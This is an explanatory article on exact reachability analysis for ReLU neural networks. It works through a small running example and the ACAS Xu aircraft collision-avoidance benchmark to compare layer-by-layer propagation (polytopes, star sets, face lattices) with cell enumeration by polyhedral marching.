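# Cell enumeration and layer-by-layer propagation in neural network reachability analysis

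## What does reachability analysis compute, and what are the cells of a ReLU network?

Reachability analysis computes every output a neural network can give for a set of inputs, or every input that leads to a given set of outputs. It is mainly used to check networks that control aircraft, vehicles and other machines, where one wrong output can have serious consequences. Running such a network on sample inputs cannot show that all its outputs are acceptable, because the possible inputs form a continuum. As Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on an untested input.

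A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant (the bias) to get a value z. The hidden neurons, those between the inputs and the final layer, then apply an activation function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z). A hidden neuron is on if z is above zero, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Neurons in the final layer output z without applying an activation function.

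The running example is a small network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer has two neurons, which compute h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2). The second hidden layer has one neuron, which computes y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1.5), and the final layer outputs y unchanged. An output of 0.25 or more counts as unsafe.

### Reachable sets and the safety question

The forward reachable set of a set of inputs contains all the outputs those inputs can produce. In the example, the forward reachable set of the input square is the interval from 0 to 0.5, since y is 0 over most of the square and rises to 0.5 at the corner (1, 1). The backward reachable set of a set of outputs contains all the inputs that lead to those outputs. In the example, the output is unsafe when h1 + h2 ≥ 1.75. Neither h1 nor h2 can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.75. Both inputs must therefore be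 positive, and the condition becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 1.75. The unsafe inputs form a triangle with vertices (1, 1), (1, 0.75) and (0.75, 1). The triangle covers 1/128 of the square's area, so random testing would hit it about once in 128 tries.

A network is safe if its forward reachable set does not intersect the unsafe set. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) formulates this as a test of whether Range(NN, I) ∩ U is empty, where linear inequalities define both the input set I and the unsafe set U. An equivalent test is whether the backward reachable set of U contains any allowed input. Each such input is a counterexample, like (1, 1) above, and certifying the network means proving that none exists.

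Liu and colleagues call a method sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. A complete method never answers "unknown", and it reports a violation only when there is one. Exact reachability methods compute the reachable set itself, so they can be both sound and complete. Many faster methods compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set that contains the reachable set and possibly other points. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe outputs, the property holds. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive because the network may be unable to produce them. Suppose that only outputs of 0.6 or more were unsafe in the example, and that a crude method gave the interval from 0 to 0.7. That interval includes unsafe outputs, although no input produces more than 0.5.

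"Exact" here means exact in real-number arithmetic, which computers mostly do not use. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used floating-point numbers for speed in *Reluplex*, an early and influential solver for ReLU networks, and added checks on the accumulated rounding error. They acknowledged that these checks increase confidence in the answers but do not guarantee soundness.

### Why a fixed activation pattern gives an affine function on a polyhedron

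The activation pattern of an input is the list of ones and zeros saying which hidden neurons are on and which are off. Once the pattern is known, nothing nonlinear remains in the network. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, show this with a little matrix algebra. Layer i normally computes

zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where Wᵢ holds the weights and bᵢ the biases. Let Λᵢ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then the same layer computes

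zᵢ = Λᵢ (Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

When the pattern is fixed, Λᵢ is constant and the layer is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. A chain of affine maps is affine, so the whole network reduces to y = Cx + d, where one can compute the matrix C and vector d from the weights and the pattern.

The same argument works for the part of the network that ends at any one neuron, so under a fixed pattern that neuron's z is an affine function of the input, say a·x − b. The neuron can be on only if a·x ≥ b and off only if a·x ≤ b, and either condition confines the input to a half-space, one side of a flat boundary. Both sides can include the boundary, because z is 0 there and the neuron outputs 0 whether it is called on or off. A network with N hidden neurons yields N half-spaces, and their intersection is a polyhedron called a cell. The cell is the set of inputs that share one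 activation pattern, and the network is a single affine function on it.

The inequalities for a pattern describe all the inputs with that pattern and, boundaries aside, no others. This needs an argument because the formula for a third-layer neuron is correct only if the neurons of the first two layers are in the states that the pattern prescribes, and those states depend on the input. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show this by going through the layers in order. The first-layer formulas do not depend on the pattern, so the first-layer inequalities select exactly the inputs with the prescribed first-layer states. For those inputs the second-layer formulas are correct, so the second-layer inequalities select the ones that also have the prescribed second-layer states, and so on to the last layer.

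The inequalities for an activation pattern may contradict each other, in which case the pattern has no cell. We can check this with a linear program (LP), the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function under linear constraints. An LP solver returns a best point, or reports that no point satisfies the constraints or that the function can be improved without limit. Over a polyhedron, it can therefore determine whether the set is empty and how high or low a neuron's z or a network output can go. It can do this on a single cell, but not for the whole network in one step, because max(0, z) is not linear.

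### The five cells of the running example

Three neurons allow eight conceivable patterns. Write each as three digits, for h1, h2 and y in that order.

| Pattern | Conditions inside the square | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 100 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 010 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | 0 |
| 110 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5 | 0 |
| 111 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | x1 + x2 − 1.5 |
| 001 | would need −1.5 ≥ 0 | no cell |
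| 101 | would need x1 ≥ 1.5 | no cell |
| 011 | would need x2 ≥ 1.5 | no cell |

Of the three missing patterns, 001 is impossible for any input, because the third neuron receives −1.5 whenever h1 and h2 are both off. The other two, 101 and 011, have cells in the full plane, but those cells lie outside the square of allowed inputs.

The row for 111 omits the conditions x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0 because they are redundant. If x1 + x2 is at least 1.5 and neither input exceeds 1, then both are at least 0.5. The cell is a triangle with two sides on the edge of the square. The third side, along x1 + x2 = 1.5, is a facet, a flat side that the cell shares with a neighbouring cell, here 110. Only this cell can contain unsafe inputs, since y is 0 on the other four. An LP that maximises x1 + x2 − 1.5 over the triangle returns the corner (1, 1) with the value 0.5, which is a counterexample to safety.

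Over the full plane, the line on which the third neuron switches bends. It follows x1 + x2 = 1.5 where both inputs are positive, x1 = 1.5 where x2 is negative, and x2 = 1.5 where x1 is negative. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) describes such boundaries as bent hyperplanes, which are flat inside each cell of the earlier layers and bend only where an earlier neuron switches. The paper also proves that two cells that share a facet differ in the state of exactly one neuron, and that the average number of neighbours per cell is at most twice the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width or depth. Both results hold for all fully connected ReLU networks except those with a negligible set of special weights.

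Much of the literature calls cells "linear regions" or "activation regions", but Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use that do not always give the same count. In the example, the square has five cells if we count activation patterns, but the network's function has only two pieces, one where y is 0 and one where it is x1 + x2 − 1.5. Both exact strategies work with patterns, so the larger count is the one that affects how much computation they need.

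### How many cells a network has

A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N conceivable patterns, so it has at most 2^N cells, but real networks have far fewer. With a single hidden layer, the boundaries are ordinary hyperplanes, and N of them in general position cut an n-dimensional space into roughly N^n/n! pieces when N is much larger than n. In deeper networks the boundaries bend, and the largest possible number of cells grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that typical networks have far fewer cells than this maximum. They proved that for random weights and biases, under mild assumptions, the average number of cells per unit volume of input space is at most (TN)^n/n!, where the constant T depends on how large the network's gradients are and how tightly its biases cluster.

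That theorem concerns averages, and Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that T could in principle grow during training. They therefore trained networks of several shapes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and counted the cells on two-dimensional planes through the input space. The number began near N²/2, dipped slightly, recovered, and never grew exponentially. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports that trained networks still typically have fewer cells than the theoretical bounds allow.

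Vincent and Schwager summarize all this with the rule of thumb that a network with n inputs and N hidden neurons has about N^n cells. One of their examples, a random network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, has 166 cells, whereas N^n gives 400, N^n/n! gives 200 and 2^N gives more than a million. The rule mainly shows that the number of inputs matters a great deal, because it is the exponent. The rule is a poor forecast for a particular problem, because only the cells inside the allowed input set count. Vincent and Schwager put that number at around 100,000 to a million for networks of a few hundred neurons, and they know of no way to estimate it accurately without enumerating the cells.

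### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Researchers have tested both exact strategies on the same family of neural networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally used a table that scored each possible manoeuvre in each possible situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table needed hundreds of gigabytes and a thinned-out version more than 2 gigabytes, while older avionics hardware calls for less than about 120 megabytes. A neural network fits easily within that limit, but it only approximates the table. In one comparison in the paper, the better of two training methods reproduced 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turning advisories. Because the networks can differ from the table, researchers want proofs about what they do.

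Katz and colleagues introduced the benchmark, which has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. N₁,₇, for instance, is the network for the first previous advisory ("clear of conflict") and the seventh time value (60 seconds). Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers of 50. The five inputs are the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The best advisory is the one with the lowest score, whereas in the original table it was the one with the highest.

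Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have. Three of them matter most here.

Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" not to exceed 1,500 when an intruder is far away (at least 55,948 feet, about 17 kilometres) and much slower than one's own aircraft. Bak and colleagues find this requirement odd, because only the order of the scores decides which advisory the system gives. The property is also easy to verify wherever the reachable set lies far from the limit.

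Property 2 covers the same situation and requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score, which marks the worst choice. Katz and colleagues tested it on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was some kind of turn and found counterexamples in 35. The behaviour was judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. In this benchmark, "unsafe" means that an output falls in the set the property forbids, not necessarily that aircraft would collide.

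Property 3 is closer to the everyday meaning of safety. When the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead, and both aircraft are flying fast towards each other, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The unsafe set contains the outputs where that advisory's score is no higher than any of the other four, so four linear inequalities describe it. Katz and colleagues excluded N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉, where the aircraft have at least a minute before losing vertical separation and "clear of conflict" may well be sensible advice. Reluplex certified the property on the other 42 networks. Vincent and Schwager later ran property 3 on N₁,₇ and N₁,₈ and found it violated on both, which makes these networks useful for testing how fast a method finds a counterexample.

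The benchmark is still in use, for example in *MUC-G4* (2025), a study of how to verify compressed networks. It also shows that a network's size is a poor guide to how much work the analysis takes. All 45 networks have 300 neurons and five inputs, so the rule of thumb N^n gives about 2.4 trillion cells for each. On property 9, which covers a narrow range of close encounters, Bak and colleagues counted 338,600 paths. A path is the sequence of on/off choices that a set follows through the layers, and each full path corresponds to one cell. On property 7, which covers the entire input space, their program went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a counterexample.

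### Two exact strategies

There are two ways to find these cells. Layer-by-layer propagation passes the whole input set through the network, splitting it wherever a neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, so that each piece that reaches the output comes from a single cell. Cell enumeration works in the input space. It starts from the cell containing a chosen input and crosses facets into neighbouring cells until it finds no new ones.

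## How does layer-by-layer propagation work?

Layer-by-layer propagation passes a whole set of inputs through a network one layer at a time, much as one would run the network on a single input. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) developed the method for input sets that are polyhedra or unions of polyhedra. An affine map turns a polyhedron into another polyhedron. A ReLU can bend the set only where a neuron's input z is 0, so if we cut the set there, each piece is still a polyhedron after the ReLU is applied. The output of each layer is therefore a union of polyhedra, which the next layer takes as its input.

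### The step at one neuron

Bak and colleagues write the method as a loop over a list of unfinished sets. Each entry holds a set and the layer and neuron it has reached. At first the list contains only the input set. The program repeatedly takes an entry from the list and advances it as follows:

1. At the start of a layer, it applies the layer's weights and biases to the set. Each coordinate of a point in the set is now the z of one neuron.
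2. It determines whether the next neuron's z can be positive, negative or both within the set.
3. If z is never negative, the neuron is on throughout and the set stays as it is. If z is never positive, the neuron is off throughout, and the program sets that coordinate to 0 at every point. If z can have either sign, the program splits the set along z = 0. It leaves the half with z ≥ 0 alone and sets the coordinate to 0 in the half with z ≤ 0.
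4. It returns the resulting set or sets to the list, one neuron further along.

The final layer has no ReLU, so a set that reaches it goes through only the affine map. The program then tests whether the resulting set intersects the unsafe set. If it does, the network is unsafe and the program can stop. If the list empties without any such intersection, the program has certified the network. The loop always ends, because every step moves a set forward and the network has finitely many neurons.

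Xiang and colleagues originally handled all the neurons of a layer at once. For a layer of n neurons, their algorithm writes down the inequalities for each of the 2^n on/off patterns, and many of the resulting polyhedra are empty. They tried it on a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, which gives 128 patterns per polyhedron in each layer. The number of polyhedra grew from 20 after the first layer to 1,250 at the output, far below the theoretical maximum of 2^49 (about 560 trillion). In an aircraft network with 50 neurons per layer, the algorithm would have to try more than 10^15 patterns for every polyhedron. Working one neuron at a time avoids this, because once an on/off choice proves impossible, the program skips every pattern that contains it.

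### Half-space polytopes

The loop's speed depends on how the program stores each set. The program has to apply affine maps to the set, find the range of a single coordinate, and cut the set with a half-space, and no representation makes all three operations fast in every case.

Xiang and colleagues stored each set as a list of linear inequalities, Ax ≤ g. A bounded set in this form is a half-space polytope. To cut it, we add one inequality to the list, and we find the range of a coordinate by solving two LPs. The affine map y = Wx + b takes the most computation. If W has an inverse, we can substitute x = W⁻¹(y − b) into the inequalities. But W often has no inverse, because consecutive layers can differ in size, and setting a coordinate to 0 flattens the set. The usual remedy is to compute the polytope's vertices (its corners), map each one, and compute a new list of inequalities from the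 results.

Both conversions can be very slow, since a polytope may have far more vertices than sides. A cube has 6 sides and 8 vertices, while its 20-dimensional counterpart has 40 sides and more than a million vertices. In *NNV*, a paper on a verification program of that name, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) attribute the method's poor scaling to these conversions. Their polytope version timed out on most of the aircraft networks.

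### Star sets

In 2019 Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the half-space polytope with the star set, a representation that researchers had already used to verify large linear systems. A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix G whose columns are directions, and a polytope P of allowed coefficients. It contains the points

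x = c + Gα, with α ∈ P.

To turn the input set into a star set, the program sets c to zero, G to the identity matrix and P to the input set. At this stage, α is the input.

The other operations follow by substitution. Applying the affine map y = Wx + b gives

y = (Wc + b) + (WG)α,

so the new centre is Wc + b, the new matrix is WG, and P does not change. The program needs only ordinary matrix multiplication and never has to compute a vertex. Setting a coordinate to 0 is also an affine map, which replaces one entry of c and one row of G with zeros.

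To cut the star set with the half-space h·x ≤ g, we substitute c + Gα for x and rearrange:

(hᵀG)α ≤ g − h·c.

This is one more linear inequality on α. The program adds it to P and leaves c and G unchanged. To find the range of a neuron's z, it minimises and maximises the corresponding coordinate of c + Gα over P, which takes at most two LPs.

These LPs have one variable per network input, however wide the layer is. In an aircraft network, α has five entries even when the set lies in the 50-dimensional space of a hidden layer. Each split adds an inequality to P, so the LPs gain constraints as the set advances. According to Tran and colleagues, a network with N neurons requires 2^N feasibility problems in the worst case. Each has at most N + p + s inequalities, where p inequalities describe the input set and s describe the unsafe set. For property 3 on an aircraft network, the limit is 300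 + 10 + 4 = 314 inequalities in five variables. An LP solver can handle each problem easily, so the running time depends mainly on the number of problems.

The construction also works for other activation functions made of straight pieces. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) splits the star set into one part for each piece and applies that piece's affine map to it. For the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant, the only change is that the program scales negative coordinates instead of setting them to 0. The paper also shows that the exact algorithm works unchanged on unbounded input sets.

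### Face lattices

Solving LPs for every neuron and every set takes a lot of computation. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that avoids them in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*. A face lattice lists all the faces of a polytope, from vertices and edges up to its flat sides, and records which faces contain which. For a tetrahedron, the list contains four vertices, six edges, four triangles and the tetrahedron itself.

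A neuron's z is affine on the set, so it takes its smallest and largest values at vertices. The program therefore checks the sign of z by evaluating it at each vertex, and splits the set only if some values are positive and others negative. An affine map moves the vertices but does not change which faces contain which, so the lattice stays the same.

Splitting takes more work than with a star set. The program first finds the edges that have one end on each side of the cut and places a new vertex on each. It then moves to larger faces, since a cut that crosses an edge also crosses every larger face containing that edge. Each crossed face produces a new face one dimension lower. The new faces inherit their containment relations from the old ones, so the program can assemble two complete lattices without recomputing either polytope.

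Yang and colleagues keep the polytope in the input space and store a matrix M and a vector d that map it to the current layer, as G and c do in a star set. A star set describes the piece of the input set with a list of inequalities, whereas Yang and colleagues use a lattice of faces.

| Operation | Half-space polytope | Star set | Face lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map | Convert to vertices and back, unless W has an inverse | Matrix multiplication | Matrix multiplication |
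| Range of a neuron's z | Up to two LPs | Up to two LPs | Evaluate z at the vertices |
| Cut | Add one inequality | Add one inequality to P | Find the crossed faces and build two new lattices |

The weakness of the face lattice is its size in high dimensions, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A d-dimensional box has 3^d faces, counting the box itself. That is 243 faces for an aircraft network with five inputs, but about 3.5 billion for a network with 20. A star set describes the same 20-dimensional box with 40 inequalities.

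### The running example, neuron by neuron

The input square becomes a star set with c = (0, 0), G the identity matrix, and P given by −1 ≤ α1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α2 ≤ 1. The first layer's weight matrix is the identity and its biases are 0, so its affine map leaves the set unchanged.

The first neuron has z = α1, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the program splits the set in two. One half gets the inequality α1 ≥ 0. The other gets α1 ≤ 0, and the first row of its G becomes zero. This second half becomes a line segment in the layer's coordinates, because h1 is 0 at all its points, but its P is still a full rectangle of inputs.

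The second neuron has z = α2, which ranges from −1 to 1 in both halves. Both split, which makes four sets. The second hidden layer then maps each of them to a single number, h1 + h2 − 1.5:

| h1 and h2 | Values of (h1, h2) | z of the third neuron | Range of z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | (α1, α2) | α1 + α2 − 1.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 | split |
| on, off | (α1, 0) | α1 − 1.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | off |
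| off, on | (0, α2) | α2 − 1.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | off |
| off, off | (0, 0) | −1.5 | −1.5 | off |

The only set that splits again is the one where both earlier neurons are on, so the program finishes with five sets. With face lattices, the program makes the same decision by evaluating α1 + α2 − 1.5 at the four corners of the square where α1 and α2 both lie between 0 and 1. The values are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the set has to split. The cut crosses two edges of the square, at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and separates off a triangle whose third vertex is (1, 1).

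The last step tests the output sets against the unsafe set, y ≥ 0.25. Only the set with all three neurons on can fail this test. For that set, the test adds α1 + α2 ≥ 1.75 to P and uses an LP solver to check whether any α satisfies all the constraints, which the corner α = (1, 1) does.

### The tree of paths

The splits form a tree. The input set is the root, each level corresponds to a neuron, and a branch forks when some inputs in its set turn that neuron on and others turn it off. In the example, the program performs one sign test at the first neuron, two at the second and four at the third. Four of the seven tests lead to a split, and each split adds one set, so the single input set becomes five sets.

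A finished set's path is an activation pattern, and its polytope P contains exactly the allowed inputs with that pattern. P has no inequalities for neurons that never changed sign, because its other inequalities already imply them. The finished sets correspond one to one with the cells inside the input set, apart from ties on the boundaries. Layer-by-layer propagation therefore also enumerates cells, but it finds them by working through the network's layers and doesn't need to determine which cells are neighbours.

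Independent programs should therefore produce the same number of finished sets. Yang and colleagues ran their face-lattice program and NNV's star-set method on two three-input networks, with 1,427 and 2,292 neurons, and both programs produced 25,312 sets on each network. NNV and the faster program by Bak and colleagues also both found 338,600 paths for property 9.

Every branch of the tree leads to at least one cell if the program tests each set's own range before splitting it, because both halves of a split then contain allowed inputs. In the example, the impossible patterns 001, 101 and 011 never appear, even as empty sets. A program that computes the ranges for a layer once and reuses them after a split can create empty sets, because a neuron that takes both signs over the original set may take only one over a smaller piece. Bak and colleagues recompute the ranges of the remaining undecided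 neurons after every split.

If the tree has no dead ends, no level has more sets than there are cells at the bottom. A network with N hidden neurons and K cells in the input set therefore needs at most N × K sign tests. For property 9, that limit is about 102 million. The actual number is lower because the early levels have few sets.

Different cells can produce the same outputs, as four of the five do in the example, so the sets of outputs correspond to cells less neatly than the sets of inputs do. The forward reachable set is the union of all the finished sets, which may overlap.

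### Recovering the unsafe inputs

The star set links outputs to inputs because α means the same thing in every layer. Each α in P stands for one input, and c + Gα is what the network has computed from that input so far. To find all the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs, the program adds the unsafe set's inequalities to the P of each finished set, then combines the new P with the centre and matrix of the original input set. Tran and colleagues prove that the union of these sets is the complete set of counterexamples. In the running example, this gives the small triangle of unsafe inputs at the corner (1, 1).

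Xiang and colleagues' polytopes do not allow this directly. Their algorithm describes each set only in the coordinates of the current layer, so a finished polytope contains no record of the inputs it came from.

Yang and colleagues recover unsafe inputs as the star-set method does, by translating the unsafe half-spaces into the input space and cutting the stored polytopes with them. For network N₁,₂ and property 2, they found that the inputs violating the property form a union of 104 polytopes. Finding all the unsafe inputs requires processing every path, so the program cannot stop at the first counterexample. The result also covers only the input set the program started with. Computing a backward reachable set over the whole input space requires an unbounded input set, which Antal and colleagues' extension permits.

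The finished sets do not depend on the unsafe set, so a program can store them and test them against other properties that have the same input set. Properties 1 and 2 of the aircraft benchmark share an input set, and Yang and colleagues reused their results for property 1 when they checked property 2.

### The waiting list

The loop described above does not specify which unfinished set to process next. Bak and colleagues call the collection of unfinished sets a waiting list, and the rule for choosing from it determines the order of the search. If the program always takes the set that has advanced least, all the sets move forward together, which is breadth-first order. If it always takes the one that has advanced furthest, it follows one path to the output before returning to the others, which is depth-first order. The term "layer-by-layer" describes how a single set moves through the network,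 so it applies to both orders.

The algorithms of Xiang and colleagues and of Tran and colleagues finish a layer for all sets before starting the next. Yang and colleagues describe this order and a mixed one, which finishes the first few layers for all sets and then takes each set to the output separately. Sets do not interact after a split, so different processors can work on them at the same time. Yang and colleagues used the mixed order so that their Python program would copy its memory to every process only once, instead of at each new layer. The order affects memory use and how soon a counterexample appears, but a search that runs to the end processes the same sets in any order.

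### Current programs

Most programs that use exact propagation today rely on star sets. NNV, a MATLAB program from Vanderbilt University, had its first release in 2020 and its second in 2023, according to VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary*. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which still offers both polyhedra and star sets, with an exact mode for star sets. It uses the same formula for videos, graphs and networks with uncertain weights. For a video, the centre is the original video and each column of G is a video that describes one way of altering it.

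The Vanderbilt team has also written a Python successor called n2v, which first entered the annual verification competition in 2026. NNV placed fifth and n2v eighth among 13 programs, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). nnenum, by Bak and colleagues, came eleventh, although it took part in only 12 of the 30 benchmarks. Second place went to vibecheck, a newer program from Bak's group at Stony Brook University that combines star sets with several other techniques.

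These placings are weak evidence of how well exact propagation works by itself, because NNV's entry usually searched for counterexamples among sample inputs first, then tried over-approximations, and used the exact method only when both had failed and the network was small enough.

In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues present another Python program, which reimplements the star-set methods of NNV and nnenum. It adds a version of the star set that saves memory by storing only the nonzero entries of its matrices. Another version attaches a probability distribution to the inputs, so the program can compute how likely an unsafe output is. In exact mode, this calculation still has to follow every path.

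## How does cell enumeration work?

Cell enumeration moves through the input space from cell to cell, crossing one facet at a time. Vincent and Schwager introduced Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), an algorithm of this kind for reachability analysis, in a 2021 robotics conference paper. In the 2025 journal version, they describe it as an "incremental connected walk" through the network's affine pieces.

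RPM keeps a waiting list of activation patterns to process and a visited set, which records the patterns it has finished with. It works as follows:

1. It evaluates the network at one allowed input, which should lie strictly inside a cell, and puts that input's activation pattern on the waiting list.
2. It takes a pattern from the list and multiplies out the weights. This gives one half-space for each hidden neuron, and the affine map y = Cx + d that the network computes on the cell.
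3. It removes every half-space that the others already imply. Each one that remains belongs to a facet.
4. For each facet, it works out the pattern on the other side. If that pattern is new, it joins the waiting list.
5. It adds the current pattern to the visited set and returns to step 2. When the waiting list is empty, RPM has found every cell.

To search only a given input set, we add that set's inequalities to the half-spaces in step 2. We do not cross sides of a cell that lie on the edge of the input set.

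### From a pattern to a cell

For a fixed pattern, write the output of layer i as Cᵢx + dᵢ, with C₀ the identity matrix and d₀ zero. The z values of layer i are then

Wᵢ(Cᵢ₋₁x + dᵢ₋₁) + bᵢ,

and multiplying by the on/off matrix Λᵢ gives the layer's output:

Cᵢ = ΛᵢWᵢCᵢ₋₁ and dᵢ = Λᵢ(Wᵢdᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The final layer, L, has no ReLU, so the cell's affine map has C = W_L C_{L−1} and d = W_L d_{L−1} + b_L.

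The same calculation gives the half-spaces. For neuron j of layer i, z = a·x − b, where a is row j of WᵢCᵢ₋₁ and −b is entry j of Wᵢdᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ. If the neuron is on, its half-space is a·x ≥ b, and RPM multiplies this by −1 so that every half-space has the form a·x ≤ b. It also divides a and b by the length of a, so that two neurons that impose the same condition have identical entries.

The third neuron of the running example shows how a half-space depends on the pattern. Its z is h1 + h2 − 1.5. Under pattern 100, Λ₁ removes h2, so z = x1 − 1.5 and the half-space is x1 ≤ 1.5. Under pattern 110, Λ₁ keeps both terms, so the half-space is x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5.

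A cell together with its affine map is the same object as a finished star set, with d as the centre, C as the matrix of directions and the cell as the polytope of coefficients. Layer-by-layer propagation builds this object by adding an inequality only when a neuron splits the set, whereas RPM writes down an inequality for every neuron and then has to identify the redundant ones.

### Removing redundant half-spaces

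Most of the half-spaces given by an activation pattern do not form a facet of its cell. In networks with four inputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons, each pattern yields 64 half-spaces, but Gaines and Bi found that a cell had 7.85 facets on average. Their upper bound on this average is twice the number of inputs, or 8 for these networks. For an aircraft network with five inputs and 300 half-spaces per pattern, the bound is 10 facets, averaged over the whole input space.

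To test half-space i, RPM solves an LP that maximises aᵢ·x subject to all the other constraints. If the maximum is at most bᵢ, the half-space is redundant because the other constraints already imply it. If the maximum is greater, the half-space excludes points that the other constraints allow, so RPM keeps it. For pattern 100 in the running example, the largest x1 that the other constraints allow is 1, so x1 ≤ 1.5 is redundant. For pattern 110, x1 + x2 can reach 2 without the third neuron's constraint, so RPM keeps x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5.

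RPM has to remove exact duplicates before it runs these tests, because each of two identical constraints makes the other redundant.

Solving one LP per half-space takes 300 LPs per cell in an aircraft network. Vincent and Schwager therefore first find the cell's bounding box, the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains the cell. This takes two LPs per input, one for its lowest value and one for its highest. If the box lies strictly inside a half-space, so does the cell, and the half-space is redundant. Checking this takes only a little arithmetic, because a·x is largest over the box when inputs with positive coefficients are at their upper limits and inputs with negative coefficients are at their lower limits.

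The shortcut finds up to 90 per cent of the redundant half-spaces. At that rate, an aircraft network needs about 40 LPs per cell instead of 300. Ten are for the box, and about 30 are for the half-spaces that the box does not show to be redundant. Vincent and Schwager also tried ray shooting, which looks for the constraints that rays from inside the cell hit first, but it did not help further.

Without the shortcut, RPM needs up to N × K redundancy tests for a network with N hidden neurons and K cells. Layer-by-layer propagation has the same upper limit on sign tests, but one sign test near the root of the tree of paths applies to every cell below it, whereas RPM runs new tests for each cell.

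### Crossing a facet

Each facet lies on the boundary where some neuron switches. For almost all choices of weights, neighbouring cells differ in exactly one neuron, so flipping the neuron that switches at the facet gives the neighbour's pattern. Vincent and Schwager still call this procedure "incomplete" because a later neuron's formula can change when an earlier neuron flips.

Suppose the third neuron in the running example had a bias of 0, so that y = ReLU(h1 + h2). Where both inputs are negative, h1, h2 and the third neuron's z are all 0. The third neuron counts as off, and its condition is 0 ≤ 0, which always holds. Across the facet x1 = 0, the first neuron turns on and the third neuron's z becomes x1, which is positive there. The third neuron therefore turns on too, and the new pattern is 101. Flipping only the first neuron would give 100, whose inequalities include both x1 ≥ 0 and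 x1 ≤ 0, so they describe a piece of the line x1 = 0 rather than a cell.

Flipping every neuron whose half-space coincides with the facet is also wrong. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x1), and a second-layer neuron adds them with no bias. Its z is |x1|, which is positive on both sides of x1 = 0. When we cross that line, the two first-layer neurons switch, but the second-layer neuron should stay on, even though its half-space coincides with the facet on either side. The rule in the conference paper would wrongly turn the second-layer neuron off, because it flips every neuron that lies on the facet unless the neuron's new half-space is the empty condition.

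A theorem in the journal version covers both cases. Let P be the current cell and P′ its neighbour across a facet on which a_f·x = b_f, with P on the side where a_f·x ≤ b_f. For any neuron, let a·x ≤ b be its scaled half-space in P.

1. If this half-space is neither a_f·x ≤ b_f nor 0 ≤ 0, the neuron has the same state in P′ as in P.
2. If it is one of those two, then the neuron's half-space in P′ is either −a_f·x ≤ −b_f or 0 ≤ 0. RPM gives the neuron the state that makes this true.

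When the new half-space is 0 ≤ 0, either state is valid, and RPM records the neuron as off. In the example with |x1|, the new half-space must be −x1 ≤ 0 after RPM crosses from negative to positive x1. The neuron's z is now x1, so the neuron must be on. RPM goes through the layers from first to last because a neuron's new formula depends on the new states of the neurons in earlier layers.

The proof by Vincent and Schwager relies on z being a continuous function of the input. In the first case, z is not 0 at points inside the facet, so it keeps its sign just beyond the facet, and therefore throughout P′, where the neuron has only one state. In the second case, z is 0 along the whole facet, so the neuron's affine formula in P′ must also be 0 there, which makes it a multiple of a_f·x − b_f. After scaling, the multiple can only be 1, 0 or −1. A multiple of 1 would confine P′ to the same side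 of the facet as P and leave it with no volume, so only 0 and −1 remain.

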